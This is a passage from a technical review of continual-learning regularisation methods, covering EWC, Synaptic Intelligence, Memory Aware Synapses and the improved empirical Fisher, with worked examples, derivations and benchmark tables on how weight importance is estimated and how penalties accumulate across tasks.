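The exact Fisher did best, and using only 500 examples barely lowered accuracy. But the penalties differ little. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 1.6-point gap between the exact and empirical versions is suggestive at most, and all five did far better than no penalty. The practical danger is copying λ from a paper whose code computes the Fisher differently. Van de Ven advises researchers to report how they compute it and, when short of computing power, to use fewer examples and keep the exact formula.

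Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, so batching, as well as confident predictions, may have contributed to the weak importance estimates in their EWC baseline.

### Credit along the training path

Synaptic Intelligence measures importance during training, so it needs no extra pass through the data at the end of a task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, divided the total fall in the loss among the weights. At each step t, a weight's contribution is its gradient gᵢ times its change, with the sign flipped so that a fall in the loss counts as positive. The contributions add up to

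$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t)\,\big[\theta_i(t+1)-\theta_i(t)\big], \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\Delta_i)^2 + \xi}$$

Δᵢ is the total distance the weight moved during the task, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. The penalty is c Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where c has the same role as λ.

In the first two-weight example, training on task 1 moved both weights from 0 to 1 and reduced the loss, ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², from 2 to 0. Each weight is credited with half of that reduction and moved a distance of 1, so each has importance 1. With c = 1, moving both weights back to 0 incurs a penalty of 2, which equals the loss that training removed. Zenke and colleagues chose the formula to have this property. They also proved that Ωᵢ equals the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian when the loss is quadratic, training uses full-batch gradient descent, and the weights do not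 interact.

In practice, training estimates each gradient from a small batch, and Zenke and colleagues warned that the resulting noise typically inflates the importances, so c usually has to be below 1. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) that Synaptic Intelligence also underestimates the importance of a pretrained weight when a task relies on it but training hardly moves it.

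### Sensitivity of the output

Aljundi and colleagues proposed measuring how strongly the network's output responds to each weight, and ignoring the loss. For an output f(x), Memory Aware Synapses uses

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Using the squared length of the output saves computation, because it needs only one backward pass per example, while measuring the sensitivity of each output separately would take one pass per output. The formula uses no labels, so the network can keep updating its importance estimates on unlabelled data after training. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always films under the same conditions, where the network doesn't need to remember how to handle other conditions.

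Memory Aware Synapses (2017) proposed measuring the sensitivity of the output instead of the loss, because loss gradients are close to zero at the end of training. Whether this avoids the problem depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the vector of raw scores (logits), a confident prediction still has large scores and a large gradient. If it is the vector of probabilities, the gradient shrinks again as the predicted class's probability approaches 1, because softmax flattens out there. The formulation in the paper suggests probabilities, while the released code appears to use scores.

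### Three measures, one underlying quantity

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* combines the empirical Fisher with a path-based score, partly because the Fisher is nearly zero at a minimum and gives "negligible regularization". The score divides a weight's contribution to the fall in the loss by ½F̂ᵢ(Δθᵢ)², an estimate of how far the model's predictions moved, whereas Synaptic Intelligence divides by how far the weight itself moved. The method rescales the Fisher and the score to lie between 0 and 1 before adding them, so that neither dominates. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with the task identity given, the combination reached 74.2%, Synaptic Intelligence 73.2%, a running-average form of EWC 72.8% and plain training 44.4%. EWC's λ was three million, as one would expect if its importances were tiny.

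Benzing (2022) argued in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, which makes such close scores less surprising. An earlier version, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020), contains the derivation and the experiments.

For Synaptic Intelligence, the link comes from a bias. Let g be the true gradient and σ the random error from using a small batch. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight by g + σ. The method multiplies this by its gradient estimate, which is also g + σ because it uses the same batch. The product averages g² + σ², when it should be g². With g = 0.1 and a typical error of 1, the method records 1.01 instead of 0.01. In Benzing's permuted MNIST runs, the bias was five to six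 times larger than the quantity the method was meant to measure.

Most networks train with Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides each step by √v. Synaptic Intelligence's importance score then becomes a sum of squared gradients divided by √v, which is roughly proportional to v/√v = √v. The average v is itself a common estimate of the Fisher. On permuted MNIST, the correlation between the score and √v was almost 1. On the CIFAR tasks, it fell after the first task because the strong penalty disturbed the measurement.

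Memory Aware Synapses scores each weight by how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to it. When the network is confident, this sensitivity is roughly the absolute gradient of the log-probability of its top class. If these gradients are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square, so the scores are roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher. Benzing measured a correlation between the two of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and nearly 1 on CIFAR.

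To find out which part of Synaptic Intelligence did the work, Benzing built one version with the bias removed, by estimating the gradient from a second batch, and another that kept nothing but the bias. The tests were ten pixel shufflings of MNIST and six ten-class tasks, CIFAR-10 and then parts of CIFAR-100, with the task named for the CIFAR sequence:

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST, % | CIFAR, % |
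|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Bias removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

The version that used only gradient noise did as well as the original, and removing the noise made the method worse. Synaptic Intelligence therefore works for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. Benzing's account also predicted that larger batches, which have less noise, would harm Synaptic Intelligence. With batches of 2,048, the method's CIFAR accuracy fell to 70.0%, while a variant that uses √v directly stayed at 74.4%.

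The measures nearly tie on these benchmarks, which a range of penalties handles well, but their results differ more elsewhere. Memory Aware Synapses beat EWC in nearly all of Liu and Chang's class-incremental tests but lost to it by 18 points in a test on a pretrained network, described below.

### Reversing the scores

Liu and Chang set out to restore the importance of confident examples. For the weights in the output head that feed class k, the gradient of the loss is pₖ − yₖ times the input to the layer, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. All of these differences vanish once the correct class has a probability near 1. Their remedy is to flip the sign of every score while computing importance, and only then:

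$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}, \qquad \Omega_{w_k} = \text{average of } (y_k - \tilde p_k)^2 \times (\text{input to the layer})^2$$

When the correct class c has a high score, its reversed probability is now near 0, so yₖ − p̃ₖ is close to 1 for k = c and the weights for that class get a large importance. In the two-class case the squared term is p², where p is the ordinary probability of the correct class, so an example at p = 0.99 counts for 0.98 and one at p = 0.6 for 0.36. The reversal therefore favours well-learned examples, which is the opposite of what the Fisher does.

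They have a separate complaint about Memory Aware Synapses, which they call redundant protection. Applied to raw scores, it gives the weights of class k an importance proportional to the size of zₖ, whatever its sign. A very negative score therefore earns strong protection even though it adds almost nothing to the softmax. Suppose an image of class A produces scores of 6, 1 and −8. The table shows the factor by which each measure multiplies the input term:

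| Class | Score | Probability | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher | Memory Aware Synapses | Reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 6 | 0.993 | 0.00004 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| C | −8 | 0.0000008 | 0.00 | 0.0000008 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Memory Aware Synapses protects class C most, although C's score could rise by almost 14 before it overtook A's. But in this example, reversing the scores protects C just as strongly as A. Liu and Chang argue that the reversed probabilities of wrong classes stay small. But the reversed probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the correct class loses goes to the others. If 99 other classes have equal scores, each gets about 0.01, or 0.0001 when squared, and the correct class stands out. If one wrong class has a far lower score than the rest, it gets nearly all the probability.

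Their measurements resemble the first situation. They averaged the importance of the output weights over all CIFAR-100 training images of one class. Plain EWC produced a nearly blank map, and Memory Aware Synapses highlighted two other classes besides the right one. With reversed scores, only the right class stood out. EWC with reversed scores also beat plain EWC in all their class-incremental comparisons. Still, the reversed quantity is the gradient of a loss the network never trained on, and it does not follow from the Bayesian argument.

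### Holding old examples in place

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts from what the penalty should preserve and derives the importance from that. Suppose the aim is to keep the loss ℓₙ of every old example n at its value at the anchor. A natural penalty is the average squared change in that loss. Let δ be the change in the weights and gₙ the gradient of ℓₙ at the anchor. To first order the loss changes by gₙᵀδ, so the penalty becomes

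$$\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_n (g_n^\top \delta)^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\delta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\Big)\delta$$

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, so EWC as most people implement it constrains each old example's loss to first order. This holds without any claim about curvature, which answers part of Kunstner and colleagues' objection. The derivation also explains why the matrix nearly vanishes when the model is confident. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights is gₙ = Jₙᵀrₙ, where rₙ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs and Jₙ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. For a classifier, rₙ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. A confident example has a tiny rₙ, so a small shift in its outputs barely changes its loss, and it contributes almost nothing to the constraint.

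Wiest's repair is to constrain the outputs. All the outputs that give an example the same loss form a surface, called a level set. The new penalty measures how far the old example's output moves away from this surface, and not how much its loss changes. Near the anchor the surface is approximately flat and perpendicular to rₙ. If the output moves by Δz, the squared distance from the surface is (rₙᵀΔz)²/‖rₙ‖². Since Δz is approximately Jₙδ, the importance matrix becomes

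$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{g_n g_n^\top}{\lVert r_n\rVert^2}$$

This is the improved empirical Fisher, which *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) introduced to speed up training. An optimiser divides by the Fisher, so the same flaw gives the examples with the smallest gradients disproportionately large updates. In a penalty, which multiplies by the Fisher, those examples get the least protection.

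In the two-class model with one score, the four treatments of a correctly classified example compare as follows:

| Probability of the correct class | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher | Reversed scores | Improved empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 1 |

Examples now differ in influence only because their scores respond differently to the weights. In this model, the penalty is the squared change in the score.

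If the network fits an example perfectly, the ratio is 0/0, so Wiest adds a small damping term to the denominator, by default 1% of the task's median ‖rₙ‖². This brings back some of the vanishing for well-fitted examples. If the median example has p = 0.9 in the one-score model, the damping is 0.0001. An example at p = 0.99 then keeps half its undamped weight, and one at p = 0.999 keeps about 1%.

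### How much the normalisation gains

Wiest ran one carefully controlled comparison. For images, a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection learned the ten ImageNet-R tasks, with training confined to small added low-rank updates. For text, a language model with three billion weights learned three tasks from a benchmark called TRACE. Wiest chose λ on validation data from five preset values, then scored each method once on test data. The image test used ten class orders, and the text test used all six task orders with two random seeds. Scores are in per cent:

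| Method | ImageNet-R | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.1 | 57.0 |
| EWC, observed labels | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| EWC, labels drawn from the model | 64.8 | 57.6 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 46.0 | 56.5 |
| Improved empirical Fisher | 66.2 | 56.9 |
| Joint training | 82.0 | 63.9 |

On ImageNet-R the normalisation gained 2.00 points over EWC, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 3.07. Drawing labels from the model instead of using the observed ones gained 0.6 points, which is within the noise. On TRACE neither form of EWC clearly beat training with no protection, so a better estimate of importance had little to improve.

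The image result is weakened by the narrow range of λ tested. For both forms of EWC and for the improved version, λ = 1 did best in validation, but it was the largest value on the grid, and Wiest did not try larger ones. A stronger penalty might have improved any of them and changed the gap between them. In a single validation run on ImageNet-R, making the damping 100 times stronger raised accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the improved version's whole gain over EWC. Stronger damping moves the method back towards the empirical Fisher, so giving every example equal weight may be going too far.

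A broader set of experiments covered five domains, but there Wiest tuned each method on the same scores that the paper reports, which favours all of them to an unknown degree:

| Domain and measure | No protection | EWC | Reversed scores | Improved empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, accuracy % | 29.0 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 63.3 |
| TRACE, score % | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Labelling image pixels, overlap % | 9.2 | 9.5 | 30.8 | 46.8 |
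| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.239 | – | 0.242 |
| Image generation, error (lower is better) | 0.068 | 0.030 | – | 0.030 |

The large gain is in labelling pixels, where a network learned 15 kinds of object and then five more, and EWC did hardly better than no protection. Uneven gradient scales may not explain this, because in a simpler pixel-labelling test Wiest found that the importance of individual examples varied about as much with the normalisation as without it. In classification, the spread under EWC covered more than three orders of magnitude, and the normalisation narrowed it by more than one order of magnitude.

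Another variant gave extra weight to examples whose gradients pointed in unusual directions. It scored 62.7% on TRACE in the five-domain experiments, three points above EWC. In the controlled comparison, which replaced one of the three text datasets, it scored 56.5% and EWC scored 57.0%. The loss of this lead is a reason to treat the other five-domain results with caution.

### Noise that looks like importance

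Squared gradients also respond to errors in the data. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, study the recognition of emotions from electrical brain recordings, which are noisy and carry unreliable labels. They split the empirical Fisher of a weight into two parts:

$$\hat F_i = \mathrm{Var}(g_i) + (\text{average of } g_i)^2$$

A weight whose gradient is always 0.1 gets an importance of 0.01, while one whose gradient flips between +1 and −1 gets an importance of 1, even if the flipping comes entirely from noise in the recordings. Peire and colleagues show that Synaptic Intelligence has the same problem, because it sums squared gradients over the course of training, and a sudden burst of noise enters the sum before Adam's running average can adjust. They expect Memory Aware Synapses to cope better with random noise, because it averages absolute values and uses no labels. It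 is still vulnerable to unusual inputs that make the output swing, such as a muscle twitch in the recording.

At a minimum, the average gradient is zero for every weight, so the empirical Fisher consists entirely of variance. Some of this reflects real differences between examples, and only the share that comes from corrupted inputs or wrong labels is noise. That share can be very large. If a network gives a mislabelled example's stated label a probability of 0.01, the squared gradient is 0.98, about as much as 9,800 examples learned to 0.99 contribute together. The exact Fisher does not depend on the stated label, so it gives this example 0.0099, the same as a clean example learned to 0.99.

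Wiest measured this in a small two-class network trained on 512 points, with 20 repetitions at each noise level. With 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples made up 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% under the improved version. On CIFAR-100 with the task named, and with each method in its best configuration, mislabeling a quarter of the training examples cut EWC's accuracy from 56.2% to 27.7% and the improved version's from 59.8% to 53.2%. Reversing the scores gave 46.0% accuracy with the noisy labels.

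### Where better importance stops helping

These repairs correct how much each old example contributes to the penalty, which matters most when some examples are far better learned than others or when labels are wrong. The repaired methods still store one number per weight. De Haan and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.09 between the diagonal and the full Fisher in their network. No method that protects weights one at a time can exceed that overlap in their network, because no diagonal matrix can match a full matrix better than the full matrix's own diagonal entries do.

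All of these measures also stay fixed during later training. Wiest notes that a single average can hide a weight that matters a great deal for a few inputs, and that it cannot reflect changes in the network as the weights move away from the anchor. On ImageNet-R, joint training was 17.8 points ahead of EWC, and the improved importance estimate closed 2.0 points of that gap.

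## Combining penalties from many tasks

The Bayesian derivation covered two tasks. From the third task on, EWC needs a rule for combining what it stored after each earlier one, and researchers use two different rules. Let θ*ₜ be the weights at the end of task t, and Fₜ,ᵢ the importance of weight i at that point. One rule keeps a separate penalty for every old task, each with its own anchor. While the network trains on task T, its loss is

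$$L(\theta) = L_T(\theta) + \sum_{t<T}\frac{\lambda_t}{2}\sum_i F_{t,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{t,i})^2$$

The other rule adds up the importances and measures every distance from the latest weights, which gives a single penalty:

$$L(\theta) = L_T(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\Big(\sum_{t<T}\lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{T-1,i})^2$$

Separate penalties for each old task, the form in which *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, a benchmark for networks that classify graphs, writes EWC, can be merged so that they need no more memory than a single penalty. For any one weight, a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. Its strength is the sum of their strengths, and its centre is the average of their anchors, weighted by importance. Two running totals per weight are therefore enough for either rule. For ResNet-18, these take about 90 megabytes however many tasks there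 are, while storing the penalties for 20 old tasks separately would take 1.8 gigabytes. The rules differ in that separate penalties pull each weight towards the weighted average of all its anchors, while the single penalty pulls it towards the newest one.

### Counting early tasks twice

Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote in 2016 that EWC could use either two penalties or one when training on a third task, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. Huszár objected that neither version follows from Bayes' rule if the old anchors stay in the sum. During training on task B, a penalty already holds the weights near A's solution, so the final weights reflect both tasks. A penalty centred on those weights therefore protects A as well, and adding another centred on A's weights counts A's data twice.

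For example, a model with one weight θ could have the losses ½θ², ½(θ − 3)² and ½(θ − 3)² on tasks A, B and C. Each loss has curvature 1, and the minima are at 0, 3 and 3. All λs are 1.

| Method | Weight after A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all tasks so far | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Single penalty | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Separate penalties | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

While the network trains on C, the single penalty has stiffness 2 and centre 1.5, so the weight settles at (2 × 1.5 + 3)/3 = 2. The separate penalties have centres 0 and 1.5 and stiffness 1 each, so the weight settles at (0 + 1.5 + 3)/3 = 1.5.

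The bias persists as tasks accumulate. With bowls of equal curvature, the final weight is a weighted average of the tasks' minima, and joint training weights them equally. Under separate penalties, task 1 keeps a share of one half forever. Any later task k has a share of 1/k while it is the newest, and 1/(k(k + 1)) from then on. After ten tasks the shares are:

| Task | Joint training | Separate penalties |
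|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

Huszár noted that larger λs for later tasks can offset some of this bias, so it may never show up in experiments that tune λ. In the three-task example, setting λ to ½ for A and 1 for B brings the weight to the correct value of 2 after C. But the weight is also 2 after B, where joint training would give 1.5, so the correction works only for a sequence of the length it was tuned on.

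Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in a 2018 letter, *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. They accepted that the two forms differ once there are more than two tasks, but defended the original by pointing to its results.

Huszár also worked out how to keep separate penalties without the bias, by moving their centres. With λ = 1 and no prior, the corrected centre for the newest task T is

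$$\tilde\theta_{T} = \frac{\big(\sum_{t\le T}F_{t}\big)\,\theta^*_{T}-\sum_{t<T}F_{t}\,\tilde\theta_{t}}{F_{T}}$$

for each weight. For task B this gives (2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 3, which is B's own minimum, although the weight never reached it. Penalties centred on 0 and 3 then lead to 2 after task C. The corrected version costs an anchor and an importance per task again, but it allows two things that a single penalty does not. If task B's data become available again, the researcher can drop B's penalty and train on the data as if they were new. Each penalty also estimates the current loss on its task. With the weight at 2, the estimates are 2 for A and 0.5 for B, and in this example both are exact.

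### When the single penalty loses nothing

The single penalty gave the joint answer at every stage of the example, and the reason is general. Suppose every task's loss is a true quadratic with Hessian Hₜ, and the learner stores the full matrix. After one task, the old loss is ½(θ − θ*₁)ᵀH₁(θ − θ*₁) plus a constant, and the penalty copies it exactly. Training on task 2 then minimises the real sum of the two losses. That sum is also quadratic, with Hessian H₁ + H₂. Its slope is zero at the new weights θ*₂, so it equals

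$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*_2)^\top(H_1+H_2)(\theta-\theta^*_2)+\text{constant}$$

This is the single penalty for task 3. The same step works for every later task, so training on the tasks in sequence gives the same result as training on them jointly, without any old data. Further training doesn't make the summary worse. EWC's errors over long sequences must therefore come from its approximations. It uses a quadratic penalty, measures the curvature only once, and ignores interactions between weights.

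### How the errors build up

When the loss is not quadratic, the chain fails at the third task. The earlier yes/no model, which answers "yes" with probability p, gives an example. Task A has nine "yes" labels and one "no", task B has the reverse, and a new task C has five of each. Joint training on all 30 examples gives p = 0.5, at θ = 0.

Training on A ends at θ = 2.20, with a stored importance of 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. Training on B with λ = 1 ends at θ = −0.61, or p = 0.35. The true curvature of A's loss there is 2.28, but the stored importance remains 0.9 because it can't be recomputed without A's data.

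A worse problem is that the anchor is in the wrong place. Training on B stopped at θ = −0.61, where B's slope of +2.5 balanced the penalty's slope of −2.5. A's real slope there is −5.5, so the real combined loss of A and B still falls steeply towards θ = 0, but the single penalty has its minimum at −0.61. The single penalty is also stiff, because B's curvature at −0.61 is 2.28, compared with 0.9 at B's own minimum.

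The model then trains on task C with a penalty of stiffness 3.18 centred on −0.61, and ends at p = 0.42. C's labels are evenly balanced, so its data pull p back towards 0.5, but they contain no information about the error that B left in the anchor. The penalty now protects that error. Later tasks can only pull against it, and each one adds to the stiffness.

Recomputing the curvature alone doesn't fix this. If the learner could use A's data to update the stored curvature from 0.9 to 2.28, the model would end at p = 0.40, slightly further from 0.5, because a stronger penalty holds the weight closer to the wrong value. This agrees with the five-dataset experiment described earlier, in which recomputing every old curvature from the old data did not improve accuracy.

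Separate penalties do better here, ending at p = 0.53, because counting A twice partly makes up for the low importance stored for A. They did worse in the example with three bowls. Which form is more accurate in a real network depends on how badly the quadratic understates the old losses, so the Bayesian argument alone cannot settle the dispute between Huszár and Kirkpatrick et al. According to van de Ven, a large proportion of continual learning studies use EWC as a baseline, so it would help if papers stated which form their code uses.

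The diagonal approximation adds its own error at every task. In the earlier two-weight example, it left the weights at a compromise that fitted neither task, even though one setting fitted both. During training on a third task, the penalty pulls the weights toward that compromise.

### Letting old importance fade

Schwarz and colleagues proposed online EWC in 2018. It uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights, but multiplies the old importance by a fading factor γ, between 0 and 1, each time it adds a new task:

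$$\tilde F_{t,i}=\gamma\,\tilde F_{t-1,i}+F_{t,i},\qquad \text{penalty}=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \tilde F_{T-1,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{T-1,i})^2$$

With γ = 1 this is Huszár's single penalty with the same λ for every task. With γ = 0 only the most recent task's importance remains. With γ = 0.9, a task's importance falls to 0.35 of its original value after 10 more tasks and to 0.12 after 20.

Fading also limits the total importance. If every task adds an importance of 1 to some weight, the total grows by 1 per task without fading, but approaches 10 with γ = 0.9. If each task's loss is a bowl of curvature 1, the hundredth task moves the weight about 1/11 of the way to that task's minimum with fading, and 1/100 of the way without it.

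Fading old penalties departs from Bayes' rule, which weights every example equally regardless of when it arrived. In the three-bowl example, online EWC with γ = 0.9 ends at 2.02 instead of 2, a slight tilt towards the newest task. Over a long sequence the tilt becomes large. Fading also lets later tasks move the weights away from the anchor more easily, whether the anchor was right or wrong, but it does not correct the anchor.

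*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* places online EWC at one end of a range of methods. Variational continual learning, like online EWC, carries a Gaussian over the weights from task to task. It fits the Gaussian by minimising the loss averaged over it, plus a term that grows as the Gaussian departs from the previous one. The method therefore uses curvature averaged over a region. Tempering changes the balance between the two terms and can make the Gaussian narrower. In the limit, the method becomes online EWC, which measures curvature at a single point. Intermediate settings might suit losses like the yes/no model's, where curvature changes quickly as the weight moves.

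### What theorists have proved for linear models

In linear regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much a learner forgets under a given penalty. In *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Li, Wu and Braverman (2023) studied two such tasks with n examples each. The inputs are fixed, the labels contain random noise of variance σ², and one setting of the weights is optimal for both tasks. The learner fits task 1, keeps only the resulting weights, and then fits task 2 with a uniform penalty of strength μ on the distance from those weights.

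The excess loss over both tasks is the sum of forgetting and intransigence. Forgetting is the rise in task 1's loss while the model learns task 2. Intransigence is the amount by which the loss on each task, just after training on it, exceeds the best possible. Suppose the average squared input to a weight is a in task 1 and b in task 2, and the weights do not interact. With no penalty, that weight contributes (a/b − 1)σ²/n to forgetting. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, the contribution is 99σ²/n. Task 2's data barely constrain the weight, so training on them mostly fits noise, and task 1's larger inputs then magnify the error.

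A penalty prevents this, but the same penalty gets in the way of weights that only task 2 can teach. Give the model a second weight whose inputs are all zero in task 1, with an average square of 1 in task 2 and a true value of 1. With σ²/n = 0.01, Li and colleagues' formulas give:

| Penalty strength μ | Forgetting | Intransigence | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9900 | 0.0300 | 1.0200 |
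| 0.1 | 0.0065 | 0.0267 | 0.0332 |
| 1 | −0.0001 | 0.2626 | 0.2625 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.8366 | 0.8366 |

Joint training gives 0.02. The best uniform penalty, at μ ≈ 0.1, comes fairly close. Setting each weight's penalty strength to its importance in task 1, which is 1 for the weight that task 1 used and 0 for the other, matches joint training exactly.

Li and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of tasks, no uniform penalty strength works well. If the second weight's average squared input is changed to 0.0001 in task 1 and 0.01 in task 2, μ must be well above 0.01 for the first weight and well below 0.01 for the second. The best single value is 0.01, which gives an excess loss of 0.51, compared with 1.02 for no penalty and 0.02 for joint training. When the penalty strengths are the two weights' importances, 1 and 0.0001, the excess loss is again 0.02.

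*A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to any number of linear tasks that share one true set of weights. The learner's penalty always measures distance from the latest weights, as Huszár's single penalty does, but its matrix may differ for each task. The paper compares three choices of matrix by the expected squared distance between the learned and true weights.

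As the penalty shrinks to zero, training fits each new task exactly while changing the weights as little as possible. If the new task has fewer examples than the model has weights, the error never drops below σ² divided by the largest eigenvalue of that task's input covariance. This holds however many tasks came earlier, and even if the previous weights were exactly right, because an exact fit includes the noise. A uniform penalty avoids the exact fit but treats every weight alike. Zhao and colleagues proved that even with two tasks and two weights, the error of a uniform penalty at its best strength can exceed that of a well-chosen penalty matrix by an arbitrarily large factor. The well-chosen matrix gives an error of the same order as pooling all the data, and so avoids catastrophic forgetting.

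These results support the idea behind EWC that some weights should be held more tightly than others to preserve old knowledge, but they depend on conditions that deep networks do not meet. The curvature of a deep network's loss changes with the weights, as it does in the yes/no model. Both analyses assume that one setting of the weights is optimal for all tasks, which Li and colleagues identify with the domain-incremental test, and neither covers a softmax choice among a growing set of classes. Their main theorems also assume that the tasks' covariance matrices share the same directions, although Zhao and colleagues extend similar results beyond this case.

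Zhao and colleagues also found that, in these linear models, stopping training early is equivalent to a quadratic penalty, provided that the learning rate may differ between directions. For example, with one weight, a loss of curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven steps of plain gradient descent leave the weight 48% of the way from the new minimum to its old value. Training to convergence with a penalty of stiffness 0.92 leaves it in the same place. A baseline with "no protection" therefore has some protection if it trains only briefly on each task, and a comparison between methods can change with the number of training passes.

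### What the penalty does at each step

Lubana and colleagues looked at the penalty during training and made no assumption about minima or curvature. With learning rate η, importance αᵢ and task-loss gradient gᵢ, one step of gradient descent on the penalised loss is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda\alpha_i)\,\theta_i+\eta\lambda\alpha_i\,\theta_i^*-\eta\,g_i$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of the current weight and its anchor, so Lubana and colleagues call the operation interpolation. Each step multiplies the effect of every past gradient by 1 − ηλαᵢ. If ηλαᵢ is 0.01, a gradient's effect falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps. If it is 0.5, the effect is almost gone after ten. Under a constant gradient g, an unprotected weight keeps moving throughout training, while a protected one stops g/(λαᵢ) away from its anchor.

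The average makes sense only if ηλαᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, a weight overshoots its anchor, and this limit becomes harder to stay under as tasks accumulate because the importances add up. For a weight with importance 10 in every task, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 60, the product is 0.6 after one task, 1.2 after two and 2.4 after four. A λ tuned on a short sequence can therefore make training diverge on a longer one. Fading with γ = 0.9 caps this weight's importance at 100, so λ must be at most 10 to prevent overshooting.

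The lower limit matters for Synaptic Intelligence, whose path-based scores can be negative. Lubana and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with the task named, one pass through the data and batches of ten. They compared the signed scores with their absolute values, and with a version in which only 0.1% of the weights could keep negative scores. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

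| Scores allowed | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 54.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Positive only | 54.5 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| Negative for 0.1% of weights | 54.7 | 56.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Plain training reached 55.2%, and chance is 10%. A weight with a negative score moves away from its anchor exponentially fast, and one such weight in a thousand is enough to ruin the run. The only λ at which all three versions stayed stable was too small to protect anything. The original Synaptic Intelligence paper allows negative scores, but its released code sets them to zero, which probably explains why the method works in practice.

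Clamping ηλαᵢ at 1 removed the instability at large λ for all four methods in the study. Very few weights had caused the instability in the other three methods, as with EWC: 12 for Synaptic Intelligence, 26 for Memory Aware Synapses and 31 for Riemannian Walk. Lubana and colleagues then split the update into two stages, making interpolation a separate step, and defined importance relative to past tasks to protect the deeper layers better. Together, the changes raised average accuracy by 6.2% and lowered average forgetting by 4.5%.

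## Why the network grows rigid as penalties add up

Each finished task adds importance values to the penalty, so the weights become harder to move as the sequence gets longer. Some of this rigidity is appropriate and some is a defect, and most of the difference can be seen in a single weight.

### How far one weight can still move

Suppose task t has the loss ½(θ − mₜ)², so that mₜ is the best value for that task and every loss has curvature 1. Each task then adds an importance of 1. When training on task t begins, the single penalty has stiffness λ(t − 1) and its centre at the previous weight, θₜ₋₁. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

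$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{m_t-\theta_{t-1}}{1+\lambda(t-1)}$$

The weight therefore moves a share 1/(1 + λ(t − 1)) of the way to the new task's optimum:

| Task | λ = 1 | λ = 100 | λ = 1, fading factor 0.9 | λ = 100, fading factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.11% | 14% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 9.1% | 0.10% |

With fading, the share never drops below 1/(1 + 10λ), but at λ = 100 that is only 0.1%, which is hardly any movement.

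When λ = 1, the slowdown is appropriate because the single penalty matches joint training. Similarly, adding a tenth value to an average of nine moves the average by a tenth of the difference between the new value and the old average. A network that gave the tenth task more weight would do worse on the other nine.

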